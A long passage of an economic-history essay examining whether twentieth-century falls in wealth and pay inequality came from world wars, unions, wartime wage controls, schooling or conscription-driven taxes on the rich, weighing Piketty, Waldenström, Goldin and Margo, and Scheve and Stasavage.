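The richest 1%'s share of wealth can fall because they lose wealth or because everyone else gains it. Piketty's account of the twentieth century is closer to the first explanation, and Waldenström's is closer to the second. Suppose the richest 1% own 60 units of wealth and everyone else owns 40. The top share falls to 20% if the rich lose 50 units and the others lose nothing, or if the rich lose nothing and the others' wealth grows to 240 units.

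Waldenström argues that wealth became more equal mainly because people outside the rich built up homes and pension savings. Around 1900, private wealth consisted mainly of farmland and businesses, which the rich owned. Housing and funded pensions made up about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 and about three-quarters by the 2010s. In the Human Progress interview *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West*, he says that home ownership rose from 20–30% of the population to 60–70%. He credits wider voting rights, schooling and better labour laws, which raised workers' earnings and let them borrow to buy homes. He thinks wars and taxes reduced many large fortunes but mattered less than saving by ordinary people. Heavy taxes on wages may even have slowed equalisation by leaving workers less to save.

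He also challenges the size of the original fall. Waldenström (2024), the journal version of *Wealth and History*, and his book *Richer and More Equal* (2024) use newer estimates of wealth before 1914. These put it at about 450% of national income in Britain, rather than Piketty and Zucman's 700%, and at about 500% in Germany, rather than 600%. In the newer estimates, the gap between a wealthier Europe and the United States disappears.

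The economist Jakob Madsen, who revised the British figures, lists several faults in the older ones. For much of the nineteenth century they include the wealth of southern Ireland but not its income, which adds about 90 points. They count some government securities twice. They also treat part of farmers' earnings as business profits and convert it into wealth, which adds about another 90 points. The older series changes source in 1920, just after its sharpest drop, of 323 points since 1913. Madsen found no change in saving or income large enough to explain so large a drop.

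This seriously weakens Piketty's accounting for Britain. If British wealth was 450% of income in 1910 and the other figures stand, the same calculation gives capital losses of about 104 percentage points instead of 256. Most of the apparent loss in value would then be an error in the starting figure. Destruction would still explain only about 8% of the smaller fall in wealth relative to income.

For Germany, Thilo Albers, Charlotte Bartels and Moritz Schularick replaced estimates of the capital stock with the values that tax officials gave to land and farms. Their revision is smaller, and they still find a lasting fall in total wealth. Waldenström accepts that Germany and France may be exceptions to his view that the wars had no such lasting effect. Nobody has revised the French series in the same way.

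### How the two methods differ

Piketty and Waldenström define wealth in much the same way, based on national accounts, but they differ over historical sources and over the questions they ask. Piketty and Zucman split the change in a country's total wealth into saving, destruction and changes in price. This explains why wealth fell relative to income but not, by itself, why the top 1% owned a smaller share of it. If every household lost half its wealth, the total would halve and the top share would stay the same. Waldenström splits wealth into housing, pensions and everything else, and asks which groups own each kind of asset. This is more informative about top shares, but it doesn't show whether the rich lost wealth or grew richer more slowly than other people.

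He also has less evidence on asset types for the years that matter most here. For most countries he interpolates the value of housing between a few scattered years. Where early figures on pensions are missing, he uses the first available one, which for France dates from 1970.

The timing helps to separate the two explanations. In Waldenström's own series, the share of the top 1% fell before 1950 while that of the top 10% hardly changed. The next 9% therefore gained share, while most households still owned little. He attributes this to well-paid employees who had begun to save. But heavy losses among the top 1% would produce the same pattern, since the share of the next 9% would rise even if they saved nothing. After 1950 the share of the top 10% fell too, as home ownership spread, and popular wealth is a much better explanation for that period.

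Paris followed a similar sequence. The top 1% owned about 65% of the city's wealth before 1914, just under 50% after the Second World War and less than 30% three decades later. At least as much of the fall came in those peacetime decades as in the thirty years of crisis before them. Using almost 800,000 Parisian bequests, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal found in *A Capital's Capital* that average wealth rose and fell sharply between 1807 and 1977, while inequality declined only slowly.

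### What Piketty's side replies

Bauluz, Piketty and their colleagues have accepted part of the new evidence, including the revised German figures and the newer Spanish and Swedish ones, though their list of updated sources does not include Madsen's British series. They still find that the world's capital fell from about 500% of yearly output in 1910 to 300% in 1950, before rising to more than 600% by 2025. Waldenström's revisions make the fall smaller in some countries but do not remove it for the world as a whole. Two members of the team, Luis Bauluz and Clara Martínez-Toledano, also helped build the Spanish series that Waldenström relies on.

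Piketty argues in *About Capital, Socialism and Ideology* that, without dramatic shifts in the balance of power, it is hard to see how the property-centred societies of 1914 could have become social democracies after 1945. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, adds that conflict is necessary but not sufficient. Wars, revolts and financial crises can break the hold of a ruling group, but only lasting institutions, such as progressive taxes, free schooling and health insurance, keep a society more equal afterwards. He also suggests that intolerable inequality before 1914 helped cause the world wars, so war may be partly a result of inequality as well as a cause of its decline.

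This brings him closer to Waldenström than the argument over numbers suggests. Both credit schooling, labour rights and democracy, and both agree that the top 1% owned a far smaller share of wealth in the 1970s than in 1910 and that the American share has risen again since. They disagree about whether ordinary economic growth would have brought those institutions without the wars. Waldenström dates the first burst of reform to the 1910s and 1920s, when the First World War and the Russian Revolution were frightening governments into concessions, so the timing fits either view.

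Piketty and Waldenström also disagree about capital's share of national income. Piketty holds that the shocks pushed it to a historic low in the 1950s. Waldenström finds that it hardly changed over the century in France, Britain and the United States, though it fell in Germany, Spain and Sweden.

Some of the measured fall may also not be real. Larudee asks how much of the dip in top wealth shares came from owners moving capital abroad, where the tax office could not see it. Including estimated hidden offshore wealth raises the top 1%'s share by about four percentage points in Sweden since 1970 and five in Spain since the 1980s. That is far too little to cancel the long-run fall, but there are no comparable figures for 1914 to 1950, when the incentive to hide money was new.

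### The test of neutral countries

Inequality also fell in Sweden, which was neutral in both world wars. The richest 1% owned more than half of all private wealth there in the 1910s and about a fifth in recent decades. Capital's share of Swedish income fell from about 40% in the first half of the twentieth century to 20% after the Second World War, the largest drop among the six countries Waldenström studied. If war caused the fall in inequality, countries that stayed out should have remained more unequal. Spain also followed the general trend, but Sweden is a better test because Spain fought a civil war from 1936 to 1939.

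The economic historian Erik Bengtsson argues that around 1900 Sweden had very unequal wealth and some of the most restrictive voting rules in Western Europe, which gave the rich many more votes than others in local elections. He attributes the country's later equality to workers and other people of modest means organising in unions, temperance societies and parties, and challenges the idea that it grew out of an old society of independent farmers. If he is right, Sweden was once as unequal as many of the countries that fought in the wars, and became more equal without fighting.

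Switzerland, which is not among Waldenström's six countries, does not easily fit his claim that all Western countries followed the same path. Swiss tax records indicate that the top 1% owned around 40% of private wealth at the time of the First World War and still about a third in the 1980s. The economists Enea Baselgia and Isabel Martínez found that Swiss wealth stayed near 500% of national income for most of the century, without the deep mid-century trough of France or Germany. This fits Piketty's account, since Switzerland avoided both the war and the great loss of wealth.

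Scheidel responds to the Swedish case by arguing that war affected neutral states too. Sweden called up troops, raised taxes and put its economy under state control in case of invasion. In Iacono's summary, Scheidel argues that wartime taxes and spending prepared the way for the welfare state, citing the Social Democrats' budget proposals of 1947–48. The argument is plausible for Sweden, but the Swiss case weakens it. In September 1939 the Swiss army mobilised about 430,000 men, roughly a tenth of the population and far above the 2% threshold for a mass-mobilisation war. German and Italian forces soon surrounded the country. If preparing for war were enough to cause a compression, Switzerland should have had one.

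The two neutrals differed most clearly in tax policy. Sweden taxed large incomes and fortunes heavily for decades, while Switzerland never built a comparably progressive system. The top share could therefore fall sharply without bombs or lost investments, and a big army was not enough to make it do so.

Iacono offers Finland as an older example, citing work by Bengtsson and others who found that wealth inequality fell there between 1850 and 1900 as growth spread to more people. He calls this a period without disasters, but a famine in the 1860s killed about one Finn in twelve, so it is a poor example of peaceful levelling. Sweden is a better but imperfect example. The Social Democrats took office there in 1932 and began to expand public spending before the war, but some of their largest tax increases came during the war and just after it.

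## How the world wars narrowed pay

The gap between well-paid and badly paid American workers shrank sharply during the 1940s. The loss of fortunes does not explain this, because no enemy bombed American factories and national wealth fell much less relative to income than it did in Europe.

*The Great Compression* (Goldin and Margo, 1992) gave this episode its name. In 1940, a man who earned more than 90% of other men made about 4.3 times as much as one who earned more than only 10%. By 1950, he made about 2.9 times as much (the natural log of the ratio fell from 1.45 to 1.06). Pay differences narrowed between occupations, between levels of schooling, and among men with the same schooling and experience. By the late 1980s, the gap between the higher-paid and lower-paid man was back at its 1940 level.

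These figures cover men who worked for wages for at least 40 weeks of the year, which leaves out women, the self-employed and most of the unemployed. The census first asked about wages in 1940, and the question referred to the previous year, so the comparison is between 1939 and 1949. Goldin and Margo (1991), in the working-paper version, found evidence that the Depression had not made 1939 unusually unequal. Wartime inflation did not cancel the gains of the low-paid either. Frydman and Molloy (2024), in *A Real Great Compression*, worked out what different groups bought in the 1930s and found that prices rose at similar rates for all of them.

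### Scarce workers and capped raises

*War Mobilization and the Great Compression* (Scotese, 2010) reports that during the 1940s the armed forces inducted over 10 million young men and war production employed 55% of the workforce. War factories mainly needed semi-skilled workers, who became scarce, so employers hired millions of women, teenagers and old people.

A large army makes labour scarce only until other workers fill the soldiers' jobs, and the women who entered the workforce could also hold men's wages down. Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle (2002), in *Women, War and Wages*, found that women worked more in 1950 in states that had sent a larger share of their men to war. The extra competition lowered men's wages and made them more unequal, because it most affected high-school graduates and other fairly low-skilled men.

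The federal government meanwhile tried to stop wages from driving up prices. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board, made up of representatives of employers, unions and the public. *The Effects of the National War Labor Board on Labor Income Inequality* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2021) describes its first decision, a raise of 7 cents an hour at southern aluminium plants, which closed a third of the pay gap with the North. The Board indicated that it would generally approve raises for the worst paid, and that highly paid workers should not expect their wages to keep up with the cost of living.

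From 1943 the US National War Labor Board set a "bracket" for each important job in each area, often 10% below the average wage for that job. Employers could raise anyone's pay up to the bracket, but they could not give a raise to anyone already above it. Suppose stenographers in one city earned $1.00 an hour on average and the bracket was 90 cents. A stenographer earning 60 cents could be raised to 90 cents, while one earning $1.20 could get no raise, and inflation reduced what her wage could buy. If employers gave the largest raises allowed, the ratio between the two wages fell from 2 to 1.33.

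Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*, calculated the maximum effect of the brackets by assuming that every wage below a bracket rose to it and every wage above it stayed frozen. In the office and metalworking jobs they could match, this would have cut the log wage gap by 0.34 by 1945, nearly as much as the entire fall that Goldin and Margo measured. But within the same jobs and places, the actual gap in 1949 was only about 0.05 smaller than in 1939. The 1950 census file has many errors, so this estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that either the brackets never had their full effect or much of it disappeared after the Board closed in 1945. Because the Board set brackets job by job, they also did little to narrow the gaps between occupations or between Black and white workers.

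It is unclear whether the Board had any lasting effect. In their 2021 draft, Vickers and Ziebarth found that jobs with generous brackets had relatively more unequal pay until 1970, and concluded that the policy did not help explain the narrowing of pay at the bottom. Ziebarth and Vickers (2022) summarised the same project with nearly the opposite result, and attributed part of the low inequality of mid-century to the war.

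### Unions under wartime rules

Unions promised not to strike during the war. In return, the Board often granted them "maintenance of membership", which required union members to stay in the union while the contract lasted. Union membership rose from about 11% of non-farm workers in the late 1930s to about 30% in the early 1950s, according to *Unions and the Great Compression of Wage Inequality in the United States* (Collins and Niemesh, 2018). Some of that growth came before the war. The Wagner Act of 1935 obliged employers to bargain with unions, and membership grew quickly after the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1937.

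The share of US households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945, according to *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021). The census has never recorded union membership, so the paper uses about 980,000 answers from more than 500 surveys, most of them Gallup polls. Union households had incomes 10–20% higher than similar non-union ones, and at mid-century they were less educated and more often non-white than other households. The extra pay therefore went largely to people who would otherwise have earned little.

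Farber and colleagues used several methods to estimate how much of the fall in the Gini between 1936 and 1968 came from union growth.

| Method | Share of the fall due to unions |
|---|---|
| Compare actual incomes with what union households would have earned without a union | 24% |
| Compare years with high and low union membership, for the whole country | 35% |
| Compare changes in membership and inequality between states | 14–17% |

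The 24% estimate excludes any effect on non-union workers, some of whom probably got raises from employers who wanted to keep unions out. The 35% estimate includes such effects, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed along with union membership. Under either estimate, other causes explain most of the fall in inequality.

To get closer to cause and effect, Farber and colleagues compared states by the value of the defence contracts they received from 1940 to 1945. The National War Labor Board promoted unions in firms with these contracts. States with more contracts per head gained more union members, and the share of income going to their richest 10% fell further. The Korean War of 1950–53 served as a check, because contracts went largely to the same states and wage controls returned, but the government did not attach pro-union conditions. They found no link between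 Korean War contracts and either union membership or inequality. The Korean War also passed the usual threshold for a mass-mobilisation war, with 3.6 million Americans, about 2.3% of the population, on active duty in 1952.

Collins and Niemesh looked at smaller areas, dividing the country into 467 local labour markets. They had no local membership figures, so they estimated each area's exposure to unions from its mix of industries in 1940 and the national growth of union membership in those industries. If half of a town's workers were in steel, where membership rose by 20 percentage points, and half were in shops, where it rose by 2, the town's exposure would be 11 points.

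Pay narrowed more in areas with more exposure, mostly between the middle and the bottom. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (3.1 points) was associated with an additional fall of 0.072 in the log pay gap, equal to 32% of the average area's fall. The result held after controlling for war contracts, local schooling and the share of men each state sent to war. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the unions from that of the Board, because unions often won their wartime gains through the Board.

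### Schooling, immigration and the farm

Goldin and Margo attributed only part of the narrowing to the war and the Board. They thought more of it came from a rapid rise in demand for unskilled labour while the number of educated workers was growing fast. As high-school and college graduates become more common, employers need to pay them less of a premium. Goldin and Katz (1999), in *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century*, reconstructed how much skill paid before the census began collecting this information, and their later work dates an earlier narrowing to between 1900 and 1920.

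Increased schooling probably explains much of the narrowing in the pay gap between educated and uneducated workers. It doesn't explain the speed of the change well, because schooling rises a little every year, while inequality fell fastest between 1942 and 1944 in Social Security records. It also doesn't directly explain why pay converged among men with equal schooling. Goldin and Katz accept this in part, writing that the fall in the 1940s "went far beyond what can be accounted for by market forces alone" (quoted by Farber and colleagues). Goldin and Margo's explanation combines schooling with demand for unskilled labour, and that demand came partly from war factories.

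Limits on immigration may also have helped narrow pay. Congress imposed quotas in 1921 and 1924, and Lindert and Williamson, in their 2016 history of American incomes, count slower labour force growth among the causes of the long decline in inequality. The timing is a problem here too, since the best-paid 1% of workers took a rising share of wages in the 1920s. The quotas may still have mattered later, if they left employers without a reserve of recent immigrants to hire when the war began.

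Millions of people also left farms for better-paid work in cities during the 1940s. Many moved for war work, so migration was hardly a cause separate from the war. But narrowing gaps between local areas account for only 17% of the fall in wage variance that Collins and Niemesh measured, and the rest happened within areas. For Black workers, moving may have mattered less than which jobs employers would give them. Aizer, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *Discrimination and Racial Disparities in Labor Market Outcomes*, found that war contracts moved Black men into skilled jobs and raised their earnings without affecting white workers' earnings. The gains largely lasted until at least 1970. In their model, the gains come from a decline in discrimination rather than from migration.

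### How large the fall was

The best-known figures, which come from tax records, are from Piketty and Saez, who found that the richest 10% received 44% of income in 1940 and 32% in 1945. Vincent Geloso and co-authors revised these estimates in 2022 and concluded that the largest declines came earlier, during the Great Depression, though Vickers and Ziebarth note that the revised estimates still show a sharp fall during the war. If the revision is right, premise 1 has a problem in one of the best-documented countries, because an economic depression is not among Scheidel's four shocks.

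Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco (2024), in *Top Earners and the Great Compression*, raise a different doubt, about wages. Corporate tax rose steeply from 1938, so many businesses became partnerships. Their well-paid managers then counted as self-employed and disappeared from the wage statistics, although they were no poorer. After adjusting for this and for employment growth, Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco conclude that earlier estimates overstated the 1940s fall in wage inequality by about 30%. They accept that the fall was large and attribute most of it to rising wages at the bottom. Their correction concerns the top 1%, so it should matter much less for Goldin and Margo's comparison.

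### Why pay stayed narrow

The National War Labor Board closed in 1945, and in 1947 Congress restricted unions with the Taft–Hartley Act. If wartime controls had been the only thing keeping pay gaps narrow, the gaps should have widened again within a few years.

The unions' share of the workforce held steady for about another twenty years. Pencavel, in *Wage Differentials, Bargaining Protocols, and Trade Unionism*, found that the most common pattern of raises in mid-century contracts reduced inequality. A 10-cent raise for everyone, for example, narrows the ratio between a $2 wage and a $1 wage from 2 to 1.91. The areas that Collins and Niemesh classed as most exposed to unions in the 1940s also had smaller increases in inequality over the rest of the century.

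Pay gaps did not stay narrow after the First World War. That war also had a labour board, which ruled against employers who fired or threatened workers for organising. But no law like the Wagner Act protected unions after the board closed, and they lost members in the 1920s. This suggests that the wartime gains of the 1940s lasted because a law protected unions in peacetime.

Public gratitude is a weaker explanation. Farber and colleagues report that in Gallup's 1945 polls, people said labour had gained more than its fair share from the war and that businessmen deserved more credit for their sacrifices.

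Demand for soldiers and weapons also continued after the war. In the 1950s, 24.6% of men aged 18 to 24 were on active duty at any given time, compared with 4.2% in the 1990s, according to *The Cold War and the U.S. Labor Market* (Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu, 2026). The paper traces the effects of military orders moving between states, for instance when President Eisenhower shifted spending from conventional arms to missiles. More orders led to more factory jobs and a smaller income share for the richest 10%, especially in states with strong unions. Spending on research and development had much weaker effects or none, and the orders that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 created factory jobs without reducing inequality.

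This is hard to reconcile fully with the Korean War result, though Kuziemko and Naidu worked on both studies. The newer study uses a different method, following states year by year across several decades. Unions matter in both sets of results. The Second World War contracts that reduced inequality came with pro-union rules, and the Cold War orders reduced it most in states where unions were already strong.

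Pay gaps can also narrow without mobilisation. Aboobaker and Skott (2025), in *The Recent Compression of US Wage Inequality*, describe a dramatic narrowing during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, but it is too recent to know whether it will last as long as the one in the 1940s.

The American case supports the part of premise 2 about need. The government needed to avoid strikes, so it gave unions security, and low-paid workers gained from it. But it needed people in factories as well as at the front, and the Korean War suggests that fielding a large army was not enough to narrow pay. War could therefore still narrow pay in this way after combat was automated, as long as millions of people had to build and repair the machines. It could not if the factories were automated too. Russia and Ukraine have both run short of workers while fighting a war full of drones.

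## Taxes, votes and welfare in return for service

A government that conscripts soldiers can compensate them indirectly, by making people who stay at home and prosper pay for the war. Scheve and Stasavage (2015) argue in *Taxing the Rich*, a lecture that became a 2016 book, that this is why taxes on the rich rose so high in the twentieth century. Their compensatory argument is that the rich should pay more tax because the state has asked others for a sacrifice that the rich escaped. Both also worked on the study of army sizes. According to the two theories together, railways made mass armies possible, mass armies required conscription, and conscription gave reformers a new case for taxing the rich.

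### How conscription changed the debate about fairness

According to *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the first chapter of the book, voters want the state to treat citizens as equals but disagree about what that means. Some think it requires the same tax rate for everyone. Others think people should pay according to their ability, since a dollar matters less to a millionaire than to a clerk. Both positions are old. In 1500, Florence brought back a progressive tax on income from land, and the historian Francesco Guicciardini, writing about the dispute, had an opponent of the tax reply that equality in a republic means equal laws and equal votes. Neither side could persuade the other, and tax rates on the rich stayed low.

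A mass war changes the debate in five steps.

1. The state needs more soldiers than it can afford to hire, so it conscripts them.
2. The rich are less likely to serve. They find it easier to get exemptions, and many are too old, because wealth tends to come with age.
3. The state conscripts labour but not capital, and owners of capital profit from wartime demand.
4. Reformers can now argue that the state itself has treated people unequally, and that a higher tax on the rich would put this right.
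5. People who believe in equal treatment can accept that argument without giving up their principle. Parties of the right have to make concessions to remain electable.

The slogan in Britain and America was "conscription of wealth". In 1917 a committee of economists wrote to Congress that a citizen who gives up all income beyond subsistence still does less than one who "contributes himself to the nation" (*Taxing the rich by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage*). According to The Nation's *The Great Regression*, campaigners that year wanted a 100% tax on income over $100,000.

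People have made compensatory arguments in peacetime too. When Robert Peel brought back the British income tax in 1842, at a rate of only about 3%, he argued partly that taxes on everyday goods already weighed on the poor. The same logic can favour the rich. In December 1871 the French president, Adolphe Thiers, helped to defeat an income tax by arguing that the propertied classes already paid three-quarters of the country's taxes. France had just lost a war with Prussia in which well over a million Frenchmen served, and it owed Germany a huge indemnity, but it did not pass an income tax until July 1914. This case fits the theory poorly, because well-off Frenchmen could still pay substitutes to serve for them in 1870, which made the sacrifice plainly unequal.

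### The same claim in a smaller war

A hypothetical example shows why the claim weakens as armies shrink. A country has 10 million people in 2.5 million households and a national income of $125 billion. The richest 1% of households receive a fifth of that income, or $25 billion. The army pays each conscript $10,000 a year, which is $20,000 less than the $30,000 the same person would have earned as a civilian. That loss amounts to a tax paid in labour. No household has more than one soldier.

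| Mobilisation rate | Soldiers | Households with a soldier | Total loss to conscripts | Loss as a share of the income of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 40% | $20 billion | 80% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 20% | $10 billion | 40% |
| 2% | 200,000 | 8% | $4 billion | 16% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 2% | $1 billion | 4% |

If 10% of the population serves in the military, two households in five can complain of an unequal sacrifice, and compensating them would justify a very heavy tax on the rich. If 0.5% serves, one household in fifty can complain, and a small tax would cover the compensation. A government with a small army can also afford to pay volunteers a civilian wage, which leaves little to compensate. Raising every soldier's pay to that level would cost an extra 16% of national income at the higher rate of service but only 0.8% at the lower one.

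Each soldier's loss is the same in every row, but the number of voters with a grievance falls. The example leaves out the risk of death. Nothing special happens at 2%, so the usual threshold is a convenient way to sort wars rather than a point at which politics changes.

In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of the book, the legal scholar Hemel points out a gap in the argument. If young men risk their lives, fairness seems to require more from everyone who stays at home, not only from the rich. In the example, 60% of households have no soldier even at the highest rate, and most of them are not rich. The case for a special tax on the rich therefore relies heavily on the third step, in which they profit from the war.

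### Tax rates before and after 1914

To test the theory, Scheve and Stasavage collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries over two centuries. The top rate is the tax on the last dollar of the highest incomes, so a top rate of 77% takes less than 77% of anyone's whole income. For six countries they could also calculate what the rich actually paid, which, with some exceptions, rose and fell with the top rates.

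Before 1914 no country's top income tax rate exceeded 10%, according to Scheve, interviewed in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. During and just after the First World War, the top rate passed 70% in some of the mobilising countries. The American top rate was 7% in 1913, 15% in 1916, 67% in 1917 and 77% by the end of the war. By 1925 it had fallen to 25%. Steuerle and Carasso's *A Brief History of the Top Tax Rate* gives the increase from 1913 to 1917 as 950%, but it was about 860%.

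Other things also changed after 1914, so *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) compares countries that fought in the war with countries that did not. It subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, to remove anything that affected both groups equally. Hemel reports that the average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in mobilising countries, and from 10% to 17% elsewhere, which would put the effect of mobilisation at 52 percentage points. Those averages are doubtful, because the chart of the two groups in the 2015 lecture only goes up to 50%. Also, if no country had a rate above 10% before the war, the second group could average 10% only if every country in it had exactly that rate. The gap between the groups was clearly large, but probably smaller than 52 points.

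Germany was one of the countries that mobilised for the war. Its top tax rate was 8% under the Empire and 60% after the war, according to DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute. The rate rose through the reforms of a new republic that had inherited defeat and war debts and had taken over taxes from the states.

The comparison is weaker for the Second World War, because rates also rose steeply in countries that did not mobilise. In *War mobilization or war destruction?*, the political scientist Haffert (2019) includes in this group Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, which Germany occupied, as well as Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Ireland.

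The top tax rate would be a poor guide to progressivity if wars had raised everyone's taxes in the same proportion. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce British estimates from 1943 that include taxes on goods as well as on income.

| Yearly income | Share taken by all taxes, 1913 | 1918 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| £500 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 18.4% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 32.2% |
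| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 90.7% |

In 1913 the British system was close to a flat tax. By 1918 the tax burden had nearly doubled for the poorest group and grown sixfold for someone with an income of £50,000. In 1913 a person with £10,000 kept 97 times as much after tax as a person with £100, but by 1941 they kept only 39 times as much.

### Votes and inequality as rival explanations

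Many political scientists would expect democracy to produce taxes on the rich, since the poor and middle classes have more votes. Scheve and Stasavage tested this against mass war using five-year intervals from 1816 to 2010. Leaving out their control variables, one version of the estimate is

top rate = country's baseline + effect of the period + 17.4 (if the country had fought a mass war) + 0.4 (if it had universal male suffrage).

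The standard errors are 6.5 points for war and 6.2 for suffrage, so the suffrage effect is indistinguishable from zero. The lecture slides give a p-value of 0.06 for the war effect, but an estimate of 17.4 with a standard error of 6.5 implies about 0.02, which suggests a misprint. In a second version, which replaces the country's baseline with its previous top rate, the war effect is 14.9 points and the suffrage effect is −2.2.

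A new democracy might have wanted to tax incomes but lacked the officials to do it, so they repeated the analysis for inheritance tax, which needs much less administration. The results were similar. Hemel adds that in 1900 the countries with universal male suffrage had, on average, lower top income tax rates than those without it. He also notes that they did not test the effect of votes for women, which other researchers have linked to progressive policies.

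Scheve and Stasavage found that past inequality does not help to predict a country's top tax rate once its past tax rate is known. Past tax rates do help to predict later income inequality, which was lower where rates had been high. This kind of test can show which change came first, but it cannot rule out a third factor that caused both, and Scheve acknowledges that it is hard to isolate the effect of taxes on inequality.

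Votes do seem to matter once there is a war. In the version with country baselines, mass mobilisation went with a rise of 1.4 points in countries without competitive elections and about 24 points in countries with them. In the version with past tax rates, the figures are 10.6 and 16.4, and the difference could be due to chance. If the larger difference is right, premise 2 should be amended to say that rulers who needed soldiers taxed the rich mainly where the soldiers or their families could vote, and that a dictatorship could raise an army without raising taxes on the rich.

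Juliana Londoño Vélez tested the theory separately. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), she found that mass war, not democracy, raised top tax rates, and that the effect outlasted the wars. But her data on wars and democracy come partly from Scheve and Stasavage, so the two tests are not fully independent.

Both rely mostly on two wars. Nearly all the large increases follow 1914 or 1939, and countries in the same war influenced one another, so the 615 observations in the main estimate provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The countries are also mostly rich. Frizell (2021), in *Making the rich pay for the war*, notes that conflicts since 1945 have mainly struck low- and middle-income societies and put similar pressure on their budgets, so the tests omit most modern wars.

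### Did the wars simply cost money?

A simpler explanation is that governments taxed the rich because they needed revenue and the rich had it. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté (2019), in *Income tax progressivity and war inflation during the two World Wars*, cite historians who take this view. John Witte wrote that in the United States during the First World War there was "little evidence of an independent interest in redistributing income through the tax system". Rodriguez thought Sweden adopted progressive taxes because they were the best way to raise more money, mainly for defence.

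Inheritance tax fits this account well. *Revenue, Redistribution, and the Rise and Fall of Inheritance Taxation* (Genschel, Limberg and Seelkopf, 2023) covers 87 countries. Countries were at war in about 5% of the years in the data, but more than 20% of introductions of the tax came during wars. Austria introduced the tax in 1759 during the Seven Years' War, and Britain in 1796 to fund its war against France. Jamaica, Kenya, Ceylon and Tanganyika followed during or just after the First World War, although most people in these colonies could not vote and had little means of demanding compensation. President Theodore Roosevelt proposed an American inheritance tax on grounds of fairness in the 1900s, but Congress did not pass one until 1916, when it needed the money for defence.

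Scheve and Stasavage reply that a need for money explains higher taxes in general, but not why the rich paid so much more than others or why rates differed among the rich. The governments in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich most. They also distinguish between introducing a tax, which many governments did at low rates, and raising it to 60% or 70%. Genschel and colleagues mostly study introductions, so their findings and the compensatory argument could both be right.

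The timing of the tax rises partly supports each side. The top American income tax rate doubled to 15% before the country entered the war, when Congress wanted revenue for military preparations. Britain raised its top rate to 17.2% in 1915, while it still relied on volunteers. But Canada's government at first paid for the war with tariffs, taxes on goods and borrowing, and its finance minister still rejected an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July, and in that autumn's election both main parties talked about conscripting wealth. This is strong evidence that conscription affected at least the timing of the tax, though war costs had also been building up for three years.

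Wartime taxes reached ordinary workers as well as the rich. *The Conscription of Wealth*, a Russell Sage Foundation summary of the early research, reports that the lowest tax rates hardly changed between 1914 and 1920 while the highest often rose fourfold or more. These rates are misleading on their own, because far more people were paying the lowest rate by 1920. Inflation can make workers owe tax without making them richer. If only income above $1,000 is taxable, a worker who earns $800 owes nothing, but if wages and prices both double, the same worker earns $1,600 and owes tax on $600. Congress also lowered the American exemption, which fell from about 8 times GDP per person in 1914 to 1.2 times in 1920.

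Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté calculated how the income tax would have worked in Sweden, Britain and the United States with little or no inflation. Inflation made the tax less progressive, especially in Sweden in the First World War and Britain in the Second. Yet the tax reduced inequality more with inflation than without it, because it raised much more money. A steep tax that collects 1% of national income can change the distribution less than a flatter one that collects 15%. Top rates therefore only partly show how much wartime taxation reduced inequality.

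### Ruined capital and powerful elites

Haffert compared top income and inheritance tax rates in twenty countries and concluded that mobilisation raised them much less where factories, housing and other capital had suffered severe damage. His explanation is that these governments wanted the rich to invest in rebuilding, and heavy taxes would have taken the money they needed to do so. He shows how this concern shaped tax debates in West Germany after 1945.

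Scheve and Stasavage had already considered destruction in relation to a different idea, that war raises taxes by weakening the rich. They found that countries with little damage, such as Britain and the United States, taxed the rich at least as heavily as France did. Haffert accepts this finding and offers an explanation. His result limits the compensatory argument without refuting it, since soldiers in ruined countries had as good a claim to compensation but their governments had another priority. It also means that the destruction of wealth partly replaced the taxation of wealth, and vice versa, so a country with both a mass army and a devastated economy might not get the full effect of each.

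One French tax shows a way round the problem. In 1945 France imposed a one-off levy of up to 20% on wealth and up to 100% on gains made during the war. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, calls it fairly successful. It drew 2.4 million tax returns from 15% of households and covered about 85% of the country's private wealth. A levy on past gains does not discourage new investment as long as people believe it will not be repeated, so a government can impose one while trying to encourage rebuilding. Much of the enrichment the French levy targeted took place under German occupation, after the mass army of 1940 had surrendered, so the grievance against war profits did not depend on having millions of Frenchmen in the field.

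Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, give the rich a more active part. In their account, mobilisation leads poor conscripts to demand taxes on the rich, while the rich, who expect to lose money from the war, press for lower ones. They argue that the conscripts win only where the elite lacks the resources to stop them. They tested this on up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century to the 2010s, and on US Senate votes on tax bills between 1913 and 2008. They found that the elite's share of national income affected whether war raised taxes on the rich.

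The 2016 book responds to a similar idea, that wealthy people capture democratic politics. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, although private money plays a much smaller part in politics in both countries than in the United States. This shows that taxes can fall without much campaign spending, but it doesn't address Dorr and Shin's point about wartime. The First World War is harder for them to explain, because the rich had very large shares of income and wealth in 1914 and top tax rates rose anyway. If they are right about the general pattern, another mass war would reduce inequality less in an unequal country than the world wars did, even if it needed as many soldiers.

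### Fairness or bargaining power

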